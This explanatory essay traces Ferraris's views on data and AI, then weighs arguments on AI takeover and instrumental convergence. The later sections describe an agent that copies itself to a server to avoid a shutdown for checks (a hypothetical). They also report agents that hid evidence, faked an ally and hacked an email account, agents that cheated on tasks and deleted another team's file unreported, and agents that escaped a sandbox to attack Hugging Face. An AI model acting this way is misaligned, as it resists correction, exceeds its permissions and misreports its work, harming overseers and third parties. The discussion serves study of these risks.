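Stefano Da Empoli reviewed the book in *HuffPost* in December 2025 under the headline "Marx is dead, long live capitalism, even in the digital world". According to the summary on the Webfare website, the plan is a voluntary scheme for using donated data, with most of the proceeds going to social purposes. That sounds more like a charity with a trading arm than like communism. Ferraris would be unlikely to object, since he writes in the manifesto that a revolutionary should find other ways of building up capital instead of fighting it.

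The sharpest criticism came from people who care about privacy. In *Comunismo digitale (una proposta politica)* (2025), a discussion on the mailing list of Nexa, an Internet research centre in Turin, one participant called the proposal "tragically unfeasible". Another, who writes as 380°, asked which computer scientists Ferraris had consulted about systems that protect privacy by design. Such systems collect as little data as possible and let people communicate and pay anonymously. Ferraris replied through an intermediary that he was working with Cerquitelli's group, that a dialogue with her at the end of the book would clarify some points, and that they were still studying the rest.

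380° was not satisfied and objected that the project fails to separate personal data, which need protection, from social data, which people could reasonably use. He also feared that its aim was incompatible with the tools he had recommended, which are meant to stop third parties from building anyone's digital twin. Ferraris's best answer is that intermediaries would sell only anonymised data. But a hospital that wants to combine a patient's medical record with her social media history has to know that both are hers. The data are not anonymous at that stage, at least, and the combined file is more sensitive than either part.

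Ferraris concedes that one person's data are worth little, and he proposes pooling them. It is harder for him to explain why anyone would pay a good price for the pooled data. He counts it as an advantage that people can share data without losing them, but this also means that a platform keeps its copy when a user asks for another, and can go on selling the information. The intermediary would have to offer something the platform lacks, which in practice probably means medical or financial records.

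It is also unclear how much of the income from AI comes from recorded consumption. Ferraris describes AI as a distillate of what people do on the Web. This fits advertising, where companies pay to reach people whose past behaviour suggests that they will buy. A language model, however, learns largely from books, articles and computer code, and its maker must also pay for chips, electricity and engineers. People wrote those texts on purpose, so novelists and programmers have a stronger claim to a share than someone who only watched films. Article 20 would not help them, because a published novel is not personal data that the author provided to an AI company. Developers also learn from users' conversations and ratings, which fits his description better.

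In the manifesto Ferraris says that the platforms' profits "strictly speaking belong to the whole of humanity". He also says that the value of data depends equally on the people who produce them and on the platforms that record and interpret them, which makes the first claim hard to defend. He could drop that claim and still argue for redistribution, since he ranks need above merit, and a person who has lost a job to a machine needs money whether or not their data helped to build it. The obvious means would be a tax, which he proposed in 2019. He now thinks the right rate is hard to set until data have a market price, but governments already tax company profits without working out which input produced them.

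## 2025–2026: whether a takeover would need a will

In *La pelle. Che cosa significa pensare nell’epoca dell’intelligenza artificiale* ("The Skin: What Thinking Means in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2025), Ferraris asks what a child has that a puppet lacks. He describes the skin as the living envelope of an organism that wants things, "a mixture of blood, sweat and tears" that no machine will ever imitate. He had already discussed the saying that the skin is the deepest thing in a human being in *Archeologia dello spirito*, and there he put more weight on the skin's interactions than on the skin itself.

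Fedriga (2025) explains in *Salvare la pelle*, a review of the book, that a robot with artificial skin would still differ from an organism because it would lack the need that drives organisms to survive, choose and desire. This gives Ferraris a better answer to the journal reviewer who had pointed out that AI systems also take in data, through cameras. A camera can record a flame, but it has nothing to lose if the flame comes closer. However, the premise is still, as in 2024, that needs arise only from a mortal life, and the book adds a vivid image of this premise more than a new reason to believe it.

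Fedriga also reports an explanation of why people expect machines to replace them. They see a machine calculate better than any human, treat calculation as the whole of thought, and conclude that the machine thinks better too. They also assume that sentences report states of mind, so a machine that produces the sentences must have those states. This is a sound warning against concluding that a chatbot is sad because it says so.

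### Hero's theatre

The review opens with Hero of Alexandria, an engineer of the first century AD, who built a small theatre on wheels. A falling weight pulled on ropes wound around a drum, and the figures moved in a fixed sequence: a ship advanced, sailors raised their arms and false flames lit up. Anyone who inspected the ropes could have worked out the whole performance in advance. The theatre illustrates a claim Fedriga draws from *La pelle*, that a machine can continue a track but cannot start one.

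The claim fits a trained AI model less well. Developers choose a score rather than laying out the model's behaviour step by step, and an automatic procedure then gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise that score. Anything that raises it can end up in the model, even if the developers did not have it in mind.

Ferraris borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba used it for the reuse of a trait in a new role, as when feathers that had kept animals warm later helped them to fly. According to Fedriga, such reuse in culture needs an agent, and only humans have the will to direct it. But no animal decided to use its feathers for flight, so a new function can appear without anyone intending it.

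According to the publisher's presentation of *La pelle*, computers want nothing and need human input "just as a vampire needs blood", so once people know this, "the fear disappears". This claims more than the book's argument can support, because a need for human input can itself be a reason for fear, as the need for blood is in vampire stories.

Ferraris presented these ideas at several festivals in autumn 2025. In Sassuolo in September, according to the Webfare website, he described AI as a repository of human knowledge rather than an autonomous subject, and said that education should teach people to recognise their own abilities in it. In Rovereto in October, he named vulnerability and the capacity to suffer as the final boundary between humans and machines. Russo (2025), in *Pensare con la pelle*, reads the book as moving beyond "alarmist narratives of technological domination" to consider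 the ecological and human costs of accumulating technology.

The website lists no talk or article by Ferraris from 2026, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on recent AI agents. These are language models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each step based on the last. A repository does nothing until someone consults it, so the description he gave in Sassuolo fits agents less well than it fit the first chatbots.

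### A goal from outside

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the opposing case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire more computing power to improve its play. By "drives", Omohundro meant only tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them.

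Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in *Superintelligence*. In his orthogonality thesis, he claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have the goal of making paperclips. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he claims that for a wide range of final goals, an agent will do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its thinking and technology, and gains resources. Despite the 2012 paper's title, Bostrom's argument does not require a will in Ferraris's sense. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he says that an agent that places no value on its own survival would still tend to protect itself as a means to its goal.

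Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the argument more briefly in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Ferraris would object that a robot cannot be dead, but a robot that is switched off cannot fetch the coffee either. Ferraris's 2024 paper cites Bostrom but does not answer this argument.

Ferraris's proposed Banks of Virtue, which would fund welfare from their members' data, provide a good test case. Suppose one of these banks uses an AI agent to find buyers. The agent is a mechanism with a single external purpose, which the bank's director has written down: raise as much money as possible for the poor by 31 December. In late November the director announces that technicians will switch the agent off for half of December to check it.

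The agent compares two plans. If it does nothing, it predicts 500,000 euros in sales. If it first copies itself to a rented server for 1,000 euros, the copy can keep selling during the checks, and the agent predicts 999,000 euros after rent. It carries out the second plan because the predicted amount is higher, not because it is attached to its existence or minds the checks. The director wanted both the money and the checks, but included only the money in the agent's written goal.

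This outcome requires an agent that compares plans by their predicted results, has information about the checks, and can rent a server. Its instructions must also give no weight to the director's wish to inspect it. A thermostat does not meet these conditions, and a chatbot that answers a question and then stops hardly does. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about systems that meet certain conditions, and designers can try to remove those conditions.

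Russell's remedy is to change the purpose. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues consider a machine that does not know the value, *U*, of its plan to the person it serves. If the machine acts at once, the expected result is the average of *U*. If it switches itself off, the result is zero. It can also propose the plan and let the person stop it. If the person stops it exactly when *U* is negative, the expected result is the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never worse than acting at once or switching off.

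Suppose the plan to copy the agent is equally likely to be worth 100 to the director or to do 80 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 50 if the director approves the plan only when it is good. An agent with this purpose would let the director control the switch without feeling respect or obedience, just as the other agent evaded the checks without fear. The advantage disappears if the agent is certain that its plan is good, and it can turn into a loss if the director often judges badly. The remedy is therefore incomplete, but it shows that a machine's response to a switch can depend on how people specify its purpose, even though the machine has no life to protect.

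### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are "pursuing goals" and "call the shots" as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition does not mention desire, hatred or a will to power.

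If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano considers such a takeover "something like a coin flip" within the three years. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That figure is presumably higher because a system with that power might not use it. All these numbers are one very well-informed person's judgement, because there is no record of past takeovers to calculate them from.

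*'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) attributes to Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton the view that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people. A model can raise its score by doing what the developers intended or by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Hinton also said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. Ferraris would agree, since he also separates intelligence from wanting. But he concludes that an intelligent machine is safe because it wants nothing, whereas Hinton fears that it will pursue goals nobody intended. Ferraris could object to the word "wanting", but Hinton's worry does not depend on it, because a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything, as a heat-seeking missile is.

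Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, given a challenge to complete, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano told part of this as the agent's inner monologue. Ferraris has good reason to distrust that way of speaking, but the fake user and the hacked email account don't depend on it.

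The case also makes it harder to rely on the distinction between continuing and starting. The institute's staff started the evaluation, so in one sense the agent only continued it. But nothing in Christiano's and Field's accounts suggests that anyone told the agent to invent an ally. If "continuing" a task can include that, it is not very reassuring that machines only continue what people start.

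### How often agents cheat

A single striking case is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. The AI security start-up Gray Swan tested for it more systematically in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, by running 20 models through 25 scenarios and recording how often the agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

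Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent achieved its external purpose in a narrow sense, as a careless employee might have.

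These results show that agents often do things nobody asked them to do, and that researchers can count such actions without settling whether a machine has desires. They do not show a takeover, or even an attempt at one. An agent gains no power by deleting the wrong file, and the test measures dishonest shortcuts, not resistance to being switched off. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

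An incident in July 2026 comes closer to what Omohundro described. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers. Faisal reports that the test should have kept about 1,200 agents apart, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unapproved bulletin board. The agents sought access to another company's computers because it was useful for their score. This is instrumental behaviour outside a thought experiment, and it seriously weakened the idea that a machine with a narrow task will stay within it. But the agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack the same month. To take control of human affairs, agents would need far greater abilities and would have to be able to keep going after people had noticed them.

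There is some evidence that small cheats can lead to worse behaviour. In an Anthropic study from August, also reported by InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Developers can fix the flaws that reward cheating and build better graders. Christiano expects this to help, but only for the next few generations of models.

### Negligence as an answer

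Ferraris could reply, in keeping with his writing on responsibility, that people chose the agents' tasks, designed the scoring and decided what the agents could reach. In the Bank of Virtue example, the director left the checks out of the instructions and let the agent rent servers. On this view, human negligence explains what looks like a machine seizing power, and the negligent people should answer for it.

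This settles who is to blame, but it does not make the event less likely. If a dam bursts because its owner skipped the repairs, the owner is at fault and the water has no will, but the valley still floods. Christiano's language suits Ferraris. He told his audience that most of them would probably die because of "an AI accident", a term that does not imply a deliberate seizure of power. He also addresses his demands to people. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he hopes governments will slow development.

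The reply therefore restates much of the risk case in terms of human fault. People are negligent when they fail to take a reasonable precaution, and Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). If he is right, a company could follow the best available practice and still lose control. The negligent act would then be building the system at all. Ferraris has not drawn this conclusion, but someone who blames human negligence ought to support a pause or strict limits rather than say that the fear disappears.

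The reply does count against fatalism. Gray Swan's highest rate is almost eighty times its lowest, and much of that difference probably comes from developers' choices. Machines also depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which is the useful part of the comparison with vampires. Yet the US military depends on people for food, fuel and taxes, and no single person can stop it. People could use the machines' dependence to regain control only if enough of them noticed the problem and acted together in time.

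To refute the risk case, Ferraris would have to argue that a machine without needs cannot keep pursuing anything for long. An animal starts looking for food again because hunger returns, whereas a mechanism, to which time makes no difference, might stop when its plan fails. This argument would make a prediction about behaviour, and it would mean that the will does something planning could not. The agent on GitHub is some evidence against it, since it tried several ways round a human obstacle. But it did so within one challenge, which does not show that an agent could keep a goal through years of changing circumstances and human opposition.

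### Floridi's agents without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, whose account of the infosphere Ferraris rejects, agrees with him that machines understand nothing but thinks they can still act. Introducing an interview with Floridi in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia (2026) summarises his view as being that AI is agency, not intelligence, meaning that it acts and produces effects without understanding anything.

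In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for such agency. An agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an immediate outside cause, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. None of these requires feelings or a mind. Hero's theatre doesn't meet the conditions, because it runs through the same scene whatever the audience does. An AI system that revises its approach after meeting an obstacle has a good claim to meet them.

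The difference matters in the case of the deleted file. In Floridi's terms, an agent deleted it without understanding what it was doing. If Ferraris says that the machine only prolonged a human action, then a person deleted the file without choosing to, knowing about it or being there. He can still hold that person responsible, and Floridi and Sanders would not hold the machine responsible instead. They distinguish accountability, being the source of a good or bad effect, from responsibility, which they reserve for agents with the right kind of mind. An artificial agent can be accountable in this sense, and people may modify or disconnect it for that reason, but they cannot sensibly blame it.

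Floridi does not share Christiano's alarm. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016) he called truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible, and the headline of the *Perfil* interview quotes him as saying that people should not try to slow AI down, but adopt it intelligently and critically. Granting that machines act does not commit him to predicting a takeover, but it does mean he cannot rule one out merely by pointing out that they have no will. He has to judge what artificial agents can do, which is much more now than it was in 2016.
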